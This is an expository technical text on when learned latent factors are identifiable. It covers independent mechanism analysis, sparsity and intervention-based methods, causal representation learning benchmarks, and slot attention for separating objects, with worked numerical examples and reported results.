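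Independent mechanism analysis keeps only the right angles. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* motivates it with a party at which several people talk near several microphones. Each speaker's effect on the recordings depends on where that person stands, and nobody chooses a place in order to offset somebody else's effect. The paper expresses this lack of fine-tuning as perpendicular arrows, and measures departures from it with the penalty

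$$C = \sum_i \log \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \right\rVert - \log \lvert \det J \rvert.$$

$C$ is the logarithm of the product of the arrows' lengths divided by the volume of the box they span, so it is zero only if the arrows are perpendicular. In the two-pixel scene with $x_1 = 4p$ and $x_2 = h$, the arrows have lengths 4 and 1 and span an area of 4, so $C = 0$. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees makes both lengths $\sqrt{8.5}$ and leaves the area at 4, so $C = \ln(8.5/4) = 0.75$.

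The paper showed that this condition rules out a large class of false solutions, but not all of them. Suppose that a ball's coordinates $x$ and $y$ are independent standard normals. Its distance $r$ and direction $\theta$ from the centre are then also independent, and their arrows $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(-r\sin\theta, r\cos\theta)$ are perpendicular, so $(x, y)$ and $(r, \theta)$ both satisfy the condition. Buchholz and colleagues found further exceptions, and *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) also concludes that perpendicular effects are not enough in the most general case. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extended the original results to data with more observed numbers than factors, such as images.

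### Sparse dependence

Another restriction limits which observations each factor can affect. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) requires that each factor be the only one shared by some set of observations. Suppose that three sensors respond to factors 1 and 2, factors 2 and 3, and factors 1 and 3, respectively. Only factor 1 affects both the first and third sensors, and each of the other factors is likewise the only one shared by some pair of sensors. Mixing the factors would make some sensors depend on more of them, so a learning method that favors sparse dependence can rule out the mixture.

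*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) shows that a weaker form of the condition is enough when there are more observations than factors. Images have many more pixels than factors, but if a ball can travel anywhere in the frame, every pixel depends on the ball's position at some time. Assuming a fixed pattern of dependence therefore suits sensor or gene data better than images of moving objects.

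### Perpendicular effects without independence

All the results so far, except the sparse one, rely on independent factors to fix the axes. Simon and colleagues wanted to allow dependent factors, using only perpendicular effects and some knowledge of the factors' range. Their generators are invertible and real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point.

They also forbid what they call purely joint variation. If two generators produce the same data, each has its own set of perpendicular arrows at every picture, and a rotation $R(\mathbf{u})$ turns one set into the other. If $R$ does not change to any order when the factors vary one at a time, it must not change when they vary together. A rotation by the angle $u_1 u_2$ breaks this rule because, starting from $(0,0)$, changing either factor alone leaves the angle at zero, but changing both does not.

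Simon and colleagues prove two propositions about such generators:

- If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the factors are identifiable up to reordering and separate stretching. This needs a regularity condition, under which pushing one factor to its extreme must not erase the effects of the others. The ball's distance and direction break it, because direction has no effect at the centre.
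- If the factors depend on one another, they are still identifiable provided that they fill a bounded region in which every combination of values is possible. Formally, stretching each factor along its own scale must be able to turn the region into a cube.

Without that requirement on combinations, the second proposition would fail. Suppose the generator is the identity map, $f(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{z}$. Its arrows are perpendicular, and it fits any data perfectly if the factors have the same distribution as the observations. The learned factors would then be a copy of the data.

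Suppose a ball moves within a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2 metres from the centre. Changing $x$ and changing $y$ move the ball in perpendicular directions, as do changing $r$ and changing $\theta$, but only $r$ and $\theta$ can take every combination of their values. The region must also be bounded, because if $x$ and $y$ could be any real numbers, so could $x+y$ and $x-y$, in every combination.

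The proof uses the fact that the map $h$ between two sets of factors takes the cube to itself, and so takes faces to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, $R$ must therefore be a fixed reordering of the axes, perhaps with some signs reversed. Each edge at a corner varies a different factor, so $R$ does not change at the corner when any factor varies alone. By the condition on joint variation, it does not change when the factors vary together either. Because the functions are analytic, $R$ is then constant throughout the cube, and $h$ only reorders and stretches the factors.

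The condition on joint variation carries a great deal of this argument. Take a unit square with its usual grid of horizontal and vertical lines. Replace the horizontal lines by the curves

$$y = c + 0.1 \sin(\pi c)\cos(\pi x), \qquad 0 \le c \le 1,$$

and the vertical lines by the curves that cross these at right angles. The new curves are level at the left and right sides, and the top and bottom ones are straight, so the new grid also fills the square exactly. Its coordinates have perpendicular effects and allow every combination, yet changing one of them generally changes both $x$ and $y$. Near a corner, the angle between the two grids grows with the product of the distances from the two sides, which is exactly the kind of variation the condition forbids.

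But the condition implies only that the two grids cannot both belong to the allowed class. It does not determine which one to exclude. Simon and colleagues describe it as ultimately a condition on each generator separately, but they state it only for pairs of generators, so nobody can check it for a single generator such as a camera.

### The experiment with 720 models

Simon and colleagues tested the propositions on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. The factors were either independent or strongly dependent, and the generators were either conformal or more general functions with perpendicular effects. In the dependent case, they mixed in some uniformly distributed points so that every combination of values could occur. For each combination of these settings, they trained 30 normalizing flows with the penalty $C$ and 30 without it, for a total of 720 models.

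All the models fitted the data about equally well. The flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. MCC can be misleadingly high when factors are correlated, but the results showed the same pattern under the Amari distance, which compares Jacobians and is zero only if each learned coordinate depends on a single factor.

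This is good evidence that the penalty works when its assumptions hold. The generators were built so that the factors had perpendicular effects, and the flows' latent distributions allowed every combination of latent values. Each observation had only as many numbers as there were factors, so none of these 720 models was trained on images. The method computes the full Jacobian at every training step, which Simon and colleagues say would take too much computation for images.

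Recovery was also worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues blame optimisation, because some models folded the latent space onto itself and stayed folded. They added a loss that keeps points near the boundary in place, which requires some prior knowledge of the region's shape. The corners the proof relies on are also nearly empty in high dimensions. With nine independent uniform factors, only about one point in two million has every factor within a tenth of its range from its minimum or maximum, and each data set had 10,000 points.

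### Whether this overturns the impossibility theorem

Simon and colleagues' first proposition is compatible with the impossibility result, though they write that it "directly challenges" that result. In the two-pixel scene, the rotated factors have the arrows $(4, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(4, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, whose dot product is 7.5, so they are not perpendicular. The rival generator still produces the same data, but the restriction excludes it.

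Locatello and colleagues had called for inductive biases, and assuming that factors have perpendicular effects is one. The propositions do contradict the looser claim that learning without labels can never separate factors, which people sometimes attribute to the theorem. Linear ICA had already contradicted that claim, so the main advance is that the factors need not be independent.

### Light, occlusion and wrinkles

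There is some reason to expect perpendicular effects in images. Two directions chosen at random in a space of 12,288 pixel values are typically within about half a degree of perpendicular, although real factors do not act in random directions. Simon and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues (2021), who used a penalty of this kind to separate factors in generated images.

Lighting is a clear exception. Suppose a ball covers a quarter of a picture and reflects as much light as the background, and each pixel's value is the lamp's brightness times the reflectance of the surface. Brightening the lamp raises every pixel's value, while painting the ball a lighter grey raises only those of the ball's pixels. As vectors of pixel changes, these two effects are 60 degrees apart. The brightness of the ball's pixels and the brightness of the background's pixels do have perpendicular effects, so the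 restriction favours those two variables over the lamp's brightness and the ball's reflectance.

Occlusion breaks another assumption, that the factors can be recovered from each observation. While one ball is completely hidden behind another, its position has no effect on the picture. Occlusion also rules out a real-analytic generator. A real-analytic function that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so a ball that disappeared behind another could never reappear.

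Wrinkles are part of what ageing does to a face, so the arrow for age points partly along the arrow for wrinkles. The two would be perpendicular if "age" meant every effect of ageing except wrinkles, but the word doesn't usually mean that. Photographs also contain few deeply wrinkled twenty-year-olds, so some combinations of age and wrinkles would be missing from the data.

Simon and colleagues answer this kind of objection by defining meaningful factors as those with perpendicular effects, rather than checking for this property in a data set. They likewise require every combination of factor values to be possible in the underlying process, and concede that real data may lack some. This protects the theorem from counterexamples but weakens its link with readable variables. Lamp and paint, two of the most obvious properties of a scene, would not both be factors by this definition.

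### Nearly recovering the factors

Real generators will rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly. Nelson and colleagues therefore studied what happens when a condition holds only approximately. They distinguish statistical identifiability, in which repeated training runs agree with one another, from structural identifiability, in which the runs also agree with the true factors.

They assume that a decoder locally stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor of $1+L$. If training determines the decoder's outputs, the codes from any two runs agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

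$$\epsilon = c\sqrt{2L + L^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The error vanishes for an exact isometry, but it can grow quickly. With 1% distortion, $L = 0.01$ and the square root is already 0.14.

Linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation. For the codes to match the true factors, the true generator must also nearly preserve distances, the factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test.

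The resulting method is to train ordinary autoencoders, varying only the penalty on large weights, and then apply ICA to the finished codes. Its average modularity score over four image data sets was 0.65, compared with 0.39 without ICA and 0.59 for the β-VAE. On Shapes3D the method scored 0.79 and the β-VAE 0.59. On MPI3D, the only one of the four with photographs of real equipment, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.45 for the β-VAE and 0.51 for the β-TCVAE.

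These are best-case results, because the team used labels to choose among the trained models. The β-VAE's scores were also taken from an earlier paper. Still, the results suggest that an ordinary autoencoder often keeps the factors in a form that a linear method can separate after training. The linear method finds the axes using the independence of the factors, whereas the β-VAE gets them from separate noise during training.

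The team also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large model trained on microscope images of cells, where differences between experimental batches can hide biological effects. They trained classifiers to detect whether an experiment had altered a gene, and tested them on plates of cells not used in training. ICA improved on whitening, which only removes correlations and equalises variances, for all six genes, but the gains were small. For MTOR, the score rose from 0.690 to 0.705, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

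### Networks made of affine pieces

*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) assumes that the true generator is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the latent space into regions and applies a linear formula plus a constant in each. Many ordinary neural networks have this form. The paper also assumes that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians, as if each example came from one of several unlabelled groups. It does not require right angles or preserved distances.

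Every piece of the generator turns every Gaussian in the mixture into another Gaussian in the data. A finite sum of distinct Gaussians determines its terms, even if one sees the sum only in a small region, so the data's distribution reveals what each piece does to each group. Wu needs three conditions to fit this information together:

- No two combinations of a piece and a group produce the same Gaussian in the data.
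- Each piece has a boundary in the data space where it is the only one to start, or the only one to stop, contributing.
- No affine map except the identity leaves the mixture of groups unchanged.

The last condition fails, for example, if two equally common groups are mirror images of each other. A learner could then flip the latent space in one piece but not in another without changing the data. The alternative models in the 2019 theorem come from the same kind of symmetry, which rearranges the factors but preserves their distribution. Wu's conditions rule out any such symmetry that a piecewise affine generator could use.

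These conditions determine the generator and the latent distribution up to a single affine map of the whole latent space, so the code could still store the sum and difference of hue and position. Recovering each factor separately requires further conditions, such as independence of the latent variables within each group.

Wu proves that a generator and mixture with randomly chosen parameters satisfy the three conditions with probability 1, but only if neighbouring pieces of the generator need not join up. For continuous generators, which include the usual networks, the result is a conjecture. The theory also assumes that there are as many observed numbers as latent variables, which excludes images, and that the learner knows the data's distribution exactly. It provides no training method. With finite data, a false generator is much harder to reject when the mixture is nearly symmetric. In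 a one-dimensional example, a statistical test needed 29 samples to reject one when the mixture was far from symmetric, and 29,211 when it was nearly symmetric.

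## Using time, change and intervention

The impossibility theorem assumes independent samples, but an animal or a robot sees events in order and can act and watch the result. Since 2016, several groups have used this extra information to prove identifiability for smooth, invertible generators, without requiring right angles or preserved distances.

### Exposing a rotation

Suppose two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, follow normal distributions with mean 0, and a learner stores them rotated by 45 degrees, as $a = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

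$$\operatorname{Cov}(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{Var}(s_1) - \operatorname{Var}(s_2)\big).$$

In one period both sources have variance 1, so the rotated coordinates have covariance 0 and the rotation can't be detected. In a later period the variance of $s_1$ rises to 4, and the covariance becomes $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$. The rotated coordinates now have a correlation of 0.6, while the true sources are still independent. A learner that requires independent coordinates in each period will therefore reject the rotated code.

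The change has to affect the sources differently. If both variances rise to 4, the covariance stays at 0. It also stays at 0 if only the mean of $s_1$ changes, because shifting a round cloud of points leaves it round.

### Telling time segments apart

The 2019 theorem allows much stranger ways to mix two sources than rotation. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) introduced a training method that rules these out too. Time-contrastive learning (TCL) cuts a recording into segments, labels each data point with its segment number, and trains a network to predict that number. After training, the network's last hidden layer serves as the representation.

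The best possible classifier has to calculate how much more probable a data point is in one segment than in another. For the two periods above, the logarithm of that ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_2(\mathbf{x})}{p_1(\mathbf{x})} = \tfrac{3}{8}s_1^2 - \ln 2.$$

The generator stretches or squeezes probability by the same factor in both periods, so its effect cancels when the periods are compared, however complicated it is. The classifier therefore has to compute $s_1^2$ from the observation and ignore $s_2$. If the periods are equally long, a data point with $s_1 = 0$ has a 1/3 chance of coming from the second period, and one with $s_1 = 2$ has a 69% chance.

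In the general result, the log-density of source $i$ in segment $\tau$ is $\lambda_i(\tau)\,q(s_i)$ plus a constant. For a normal distribution, for example, $q(s)$ can be $-s^2/2$. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the learned features equal the values $q(s_i)$ up to an invertible linear mixture, which linear ICA can undo. If $q$ squares the sources, this loses the sign of each one. They show that the signs can be recovered in principle when $q$ depends only on a source's absolute value, but say the procedure may be very hard to carry out.

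The proof assumes unlimited data, sources that are independent within each segment, and variances that change sufficiently independently of each other. With $n$ sources, the last condition requires at least $n+1$ segments. The segments with variances (1, 1) and (4, 1) provide information only about $s_1$, and adding a third with variances (1, 4) would satisfy this condition.

On artificial mixtures of 20 sources, TCL recovered the sources reasonably well where three other methods failed, though less well as the mixing became more nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Morioka also tested it on brain activity recorded from nine volunteers with 306 magnetic sensors. They trained the network on recordings made while the volunteers rested, then used its features to classify whether the volunteers were hearing, seeing or feeling something, or resting between stimuli. TCL's features consistently gave more accurate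 classification than those from the other methods. Nobody knows the true sources of such recordings, so the experiment shows that the features were useful but not that they matched the sources.

### Any second variable

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem and co-workers let the prior depend on any additional observed variable $\mathbf{u}$, such as a time index, a class label or the previous data point. The latent variables must be independent once $\mathbf{u}$ is known. This identifiable VAE, or iVAE, also allows noisy observations and fewer latent variables than observed ones, so in principle it suits images.

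If each of $n$ latent variables has $k$ adjustable parameters, the theorem requires $nk+1$ values of $\mathbf{u}$ whose parameters differ in enough independent ways. Ten normally distributed variables whose means and variances both change would need 21 values. Under further smoothness conditions, the variables can then be recovered, up to their order and a separate stretching of each. As before, though, a rotation of normal variables cannot be detected if only their means change, however many values $\mathbf{u}$ takes.

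On artificial data with five sources and 40 segments, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources. The test favoured the iVAE because the data came from the kind of process the theorem assumes. The team also withdrew a claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, after finding an error in the proof.

Khemakhem and co-workers also applied the iVAE to brain scans to infer which parts of the hippocampal region influence which others. Two of the connections it found were anatomically impossible, but both could represent indirect influences. Some of TCL's errors could not be explained this way. Anatomy provides a check on the connections but not on the latent variables behind them.

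In the theory of piecewise affine generators, Wu replaces $\mathbf{u}$ with unlabelled groups, and two groups are usually enough. But without labels, differences between the groups no longer suffice, so the theory also needs its condition on boundaries.

### Pairs that share some factors

Two frames taken a moment apart usually have a lot in common. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) models this with pairs of images. The second image keeps some factors of the first, and the remaining $k$ factors take new random values. The learner is not given the changed factors' identities or values.

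If only a ball's position changes between two images, a code that stores the sum and difference of hue and position changes in both coordinates, even though the hue is the same. Locatello and colleagues prove that any model that matches the distribution of pairs must recover the factors, up to their order and a separate stretching of each, provided that $k$ is known and the generator is smooth and invertible. For each factor, it must also be possible to draw two pairs in which that factor is the only one that stays fixed in both. If a ball's hue and brightness always changed together, comparing pairs could not separate them.

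Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates $k$ separately for each pair. It measures how far the encoder's distributions for the two images differ in each coordinate and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference. With differences of 0.1, 0.3 and 5.1, the threshold is 2.6, so the method treats the first two coordinates as shared and replaces their values with an average. This works only if at least one factor stayed the same.

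The team trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets, one of which consisted of photographs of a robot platform. They report that the models reliably separated the factors and that the team could choose among the models without labels. Both had been difficult with VAEs trained on single images. But the team assembled the pairs according to the assumed rule, even for the real photographs.

### Small steps and rare jumps

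In real video, factors seldom stay exactly fixed or jump to random values. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between video frames, using outlines marked by other researchers. Most changes were tiny and a few were large, so their distribution had a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution.

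Their model gives a change $\Delta_i$ in factor $i$ a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\lambda\,\lvert\Delta_i\rvert^{\alpha}\right).$$

A normal distribution has $\alpha = 2$, and smaller values mean sparser changes. The best fit to the videos was about 0.5. Suppose a ball moves one unit sideways and not at all vertically. A code that separates the two directions records changes of 1 and 0, while a code rotated by 45 degrees records a change of 0.71 in each coordinate. With $\alpha = 2$, the total of $\lvert\Delta_i\rvert^{\alpha}$ is 1 for both codes, so they are equally probable under the model. With $\alpha = 1$, the total is 1 for the separated code and 1.41 for the rotated one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the rotated code's total rises to 1.68, while the separated code's stays at 1. A smaller total means a higher probability, so sparse changes make the separated code more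 probable.

Klindt and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than 2, a model that matches the distribution of consecutive frames recovers the factors up to order and sign. The map between two such models must preserve lengths and distances in the latent space, so it can only be a rotation or reflection. Sparsity rules out all of these except reorderings and sign flips. The theorem assumes the factors change independently and the model uses the true values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. The videos violate the first assumption, because an object's movement often changes its position and apparent size together.

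Their method, SlowVAE, adds this preference to a VAE, with $\alpha = 1$ to simplify the mathematics. On silhouettes of pedestrians filmed from a car, with frames about 0.15 seconds apart, it had an average MCC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for Ada-GVAE. Silhouettes are simpler than raw video because they leave out clothing, lighting and background. On simple drawn shapes that followed the movements of real objects, SlowVAE scored 0.49 and Ada-GVAE 0.48. SlowVAE was also among the models that disentangled less well after Zietlow and colleagues added a faint pattern to the images, so its theorem did not protect it from the biases of VAE training.

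### Sparse mechanisms and interventions

A learner that acts can also learn which of its actions affect which variables. Suppose a robot has one button that moves a ball and another that changes the ball's hue. If the learner represents position and hue as separate coordinates, each button affects one coordinate, which makes two links. If its coordinates are the sum and difference of position and hue, each button affects both, which makes four links. Preferring fewer links therefore selects the separate coordinates. In 2022, Sébastien Lachapelle and co-workers developed this preference into a principle called mechanism sparsity, which covers links from actions and from earlier latent variables.

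The preference for fewer links can select the wrong code, as in the earlier example of coloured lighting. If the first button also shifts the ball's hue in step with its position, the true factors need three links, but a code made of position and the difference between hue and position needs only two. Proofs of this kind must therefore also restrict the pattern of links. According to Wu, they assume smooth and usually invertible generators as well.

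Causal representation learning also allows the latent variables to cause one another, as altitude affects temperature. It aims to recover both the variables and the causal links between them. Its main tool is the intervention, which changes how one variable gets its value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For instance, a heater with a thermostat sets a hut's temperature regardless of altitude. An intervention is hard if, like this one, it cuts the variable off from its usual causes, and soft if it only changes their influence.

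Suppose one intervention draws a ball's hue $h$ from a normal distribution with variance 1 and another draws it with variance 4. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart learns the same log ratio as before, $\frac{3}{8}h^2 - \ln 2$. Its slope is $0.75h$ along the hue coordinate and 0 along all others. If a code mixes hue and position by a 45-degree rotation, the slope is $0.53h$ along both coordinates. The learner can therefore look for a code in which each such log ratio changes along only one coordinate.

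*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the strongest results for general smooth generators. Every intervention must be hard and target exactly one variable. Each variable needs two interventions with clearly different effects, so ten variables require twenty datasets. The samples within each dataset must be independent, and the learner must know the number of latent variables.

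### Who supplies the extra information

None of these methods needs the value of any factor for any image. They differ in what they need instead.

| Method | Extra information | Who or what supplies it | Unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | segment numbers | a clock | yes |
| iVAE | any second variable | a clock, or a person who assigns classes | only if nobody assigns labels |
| Ada-GVAE | pairs that share factors | a camera, or whoever builds the pairs | Locatello and colleagues call it weakly supervised |
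| SlowVAE | order of frames | a camera | yes, according to Klindt and colleagues |
| Mechanism sparsity | order of frames or a record of actions | a camera, or the learner's own actions | yes, if the learner keeps the record |
| Causal representation learning | data sorted by intervention | whoever intervenes | without labels for images, but with a controlled experiment |

Klindt and colleagues and Locatello and colleagues disagree mostly about the word "unsupervised", since both methods can train on pairs of neighbouring frames. The ability to intervene matters more in practice. A robot can move its own joints, but it cannot set the weather, and pushing one object often moves another.

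### A light tunnel

Researchers have tested most methods for causal representation learning on artificial data that meet the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a real device, a light tunnel with a lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several light sensors. The experimenters set the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters, so they know the true values of all five factors. The physics is simple, and the amount of light reaching the camera varies roughly with the squared cosine of the angle between the filters. A network trained with labels could recover all five factors from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

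They tested three methods, each with the extra information it requires:

- **Contrastive learning from interventions** received 10,000 images for each of six settings, one without an intervention and one for each input. Its MCC was 0.29 on real images and 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator. The real camera and lamp add noise, which the method's implementation assumes away.
- **Learning from several views** tries to recover the factors that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, but it failed to recover either filter angle from the camera and an angle sensor, although each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly.
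- **CITRIS** learns from sequences and must know at every step which input the experimenters changed. The average $R^2$ between each input and the coordinates meant for it was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, where 1 would be perfect.

The first failure seems to come from a false assumption about noise. The other two methods did no better on simulated data, so unrealistic assumptions cannot fully explain the failures, and training problems probably contributed. Gamella and colleagues searched many settings, reproduced earlier synthetic results and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they could not rule out that other networks or more data would help. They also skipped a step that CITRIS's developers used to choose models, because it requires the true factors.

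The test covers only how the inputs produce images. The experimenters programmed the causal links among the inputs, so the results provide no evidence about whether real causes behave as the theories assume.

### Blocks of variables in a robot arm

Acartürk and colleagues respond to such difficulties by recovering all the variables that the available interventions affect as a single block, rather than separating every variable. Their theorem allows soft interventions that target several unknown variables at once. Every direct cause of a variable in the block must also be in the block, and the interventions together must change the block in as many independent directions as it has variables. The learned block then contains no information from outside it, but the variables within it can remain thoroughly mixed.

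The experiments tested two versions of the approach on a simulated robot arm with six joints, seen by two virtual cameras. The first version met all the strict assumptions and was designed to recover each joint angle separately. Its typical errors ranged from about 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 for the worst. A supervised system trained on about 6,500 labelled poses did about as well on some joints and better on others. With labels for the whole data set, the supervised system's errors were 2 to 6 degrees. The unsupervised version needed 1,000 labelled samples after training to convert its coordinates into angles.

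The second version used videos in which each set of movements mainly turned one joint but slightly moved the others. The block now consisted of all six angles, and nothing else in the scene varied. The experiment therefore tested whether the information would gather in six chosen coordinates of a larger code. It did not test whether the method could separate the joints from each other or from other factors. With a 32-number code, those six coordinates explained 61% of the variation in the angles, compared with 23% without the penalty that encourages gathering. The penalty also reduced the variation explained by the whole code from 77% to 67%. These figures come from a single random seed.

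The simulation also showed how much the theory depends on an invertible generator. When one camera's angle consistently hid a joint, the method had trouble recovering that joint, and the team needed the second camera to fix this.

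## What counts as an object, and how slot attention separates objects

The methods described so far give each factor its own coordinate. This works when every picture shows the same things, such as one shape or one robot arm, but fails when a scene contains several objects.

### The binding problem

If a learner has one coordinate each for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", a picture of a red square and a blue circle activates all four. A picture of a blue square and a red circle activates the same four, so the code does not distinguish the two pictures. This is an example of the binding problem, a term from neuroscience for the general difficulty of combining pieces of information that belong together. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the ambiguity with a red apple and a green pear, and credits Rosenblatt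 with pointing out a simple form of it in 1961.

One fix would be to give each combination of properties its own coordinate. Eight colours, three shapes and two sizes would take 48 coordinates, and nothing learned about red cubes would carry over to red spheres. Another would be to list the objects in a fixed order, with coordinates for the colour of the first object, the colour of the second, and so on. But a picture has no first object, and six objects can be listed in 720 orders.

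An ordinary VAE does not reliably separate objects. Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, trained the same VAE on scenes with one object and on scenes with several. In latent traversals, the VAE trained on single-object scenes had coordinates with recognisable meanings, while single coordinates of the one trained on multi-object scenes mixed several properties and several objects.

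Slots avoid ambiguity about which colour goes with which shape by storing "red, square" in one vector and "blue, circle" in another. Because slots are interchangeable, a network that learns to read colour from one slot can read it from any slot.

Some designs tie each slot to a place in the image or to a category of object. Greff and colleagues point out that an object may change slots when it moves if slots belong to places, and that slots tied to categories cannot store two objects of the same category. Fully interchangeable slots avoid both problems, but if identical slots receive the same image and follow the same rule, they will all end up with the same content. Something has to make them differ, and what one slot stores has to depend on what the others store.

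### Slot attention step by step

Slot attention solves this with random starting values and a competition for parts of the image. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. (Francesco Locatello was also the first author of the 2019 impossibility theorem.)

A convolutional network first turns the image into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each location, and adds information about where each location is. The method then draws $K$ slots at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ it learns:

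$$s_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \operatorname{diag}(\sigma)), \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

Next it computes a score for every pair of a location and a slot. Two learned linear maps, $k$ and $q$, convert features and slots into vectors of the same length $D$, and the score is their scaled dot product:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

A softmax turns the scores into shares. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total over all slots:

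$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

If two slots have scores of 2 and 0 for one pixel, their shares of the pixel are $7.39/8.39 = 0.88$ and $1/8.39 = 0.12$, since $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$. If the second slot's score rose to 2, both shares would be 0.5, so the first slot would lose part of the pixel although its own score had not changed. Researchers call this competition between slots. Ordinary attention instead divides by the total over locations, which would allow every slot to concentrate on the same object.

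Each slot then receives the average of the features at all locations, weighted by its shares:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i A_{ij}},$$

where $v$ is a third learned linear map. Because of the division, a slot that covers a large object does not receive a larger update than one that covers a small object. Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of an old value to keep, combines the average with the slot's previous value:

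$$s_j \leftarrow \text{GRU}(s_j, u_j).$$

Another small network can refine the result. All slots use the same weights, and the method repeats the steps from the scores onwards three times during training.

A simplified example shows why repetition helps. Suppose half of the locations belong to a red ball with feature $(1, 0)$ and half to a blue ball with feature $(0, 1)$. Two slots start at $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. The score is four times the dot product, and each slot takes the weighted average as its new value. At a red location the scores are 2.4 and 1.6, so the first slot's share is 0.69, and its new value is $(0.69, 0.31)$. Its share of the red locations grows to 0.82 in the second round and 0.93 in the third. If both slots started at $(0.5, 0.5)$, they would split every location equally in every round.

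To train the system without labels, a decoder turns the slots back into an image. It copies a slot's vector to every position on a grid, adds the coordinates of each position, and runs a convolutional network over the result. The output for slot $j$ is a colour $c_{ij}$ and a mask value for every pixel $i$. A second softmax across slots converts the mask values into shares $m_{ij}$, and the reconstructed pixel is

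$$\hat{p}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_{ij}\, c_{ij}.$$

Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image. No part of this objective mentions objects.

### MONet and IODINE

Two methods from 2019 already divided scenes among slots. MONet (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) produces its masks one after another. At each step, a network assigns the new mask a fraction of what earlier masks have left of each pixel. If the first mask takes 0.7 of a pixel and the second takes half of the remainder, the second gets 0.15. The last mask gets whatever is left. A VAE then encodes and decodes the region under each mask. IODINE (Greff and colleagues, 2019) instead starts with a guess for all slots, then repeatedly decodes them, compares the result with the image, and corrects them. According to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*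 (2020), the two methods use the same model of how slots produce an image but infer the slots differently. Slot attention also refines all slots together, but it decodes only once. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-drawn scenes with up to six cubes, spheres and cylinders, it trained in about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, whereas IODINE took about seven days.

### Scoring the masks

Researchers usually test these methods by comparing their masks with the true outlines of the objects. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) considers every pair of pixels and asks whether the two segmentations agree on grouping the pair together or apart. If RI is the share of pairs on which they agree, and $\mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]$ is the share expected by chance, then

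$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}.$$

The score is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. FG-ARI, the foreground version, uses only pixels that belong to objects.

For each true object, mean best overlap (mBO) finds the predicted mask with the highest intersection over union, which is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. It then averages these values over the objects.

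Suppose a scene has two balls of 100 pixels each, and each predicted mask contains one whole ball and 300 pixels of floor. FG-ARI is 1 because it is computed only on the balls' pixels. But each mask's intersection over union with its ball is $100/400$, so mBO is only 0.25.

The 2020 experiments used FG-ARI. Multi-dSprites contains overlapping coloured 2D shapes, and Tetrominoes contains three Tetris-like pieces per image. The scores below are percentages averaged over five random seeds.

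| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The Slot MLP baseline replaces slot attention with an ordinary network that outputs its slots in a fixed order. The slot attention score on Tetrominoes excludes one failed run, which split the images into stripes. Locatello and colleagues note that such a run is easy to spot without labels because its reconstruction error is much higher.

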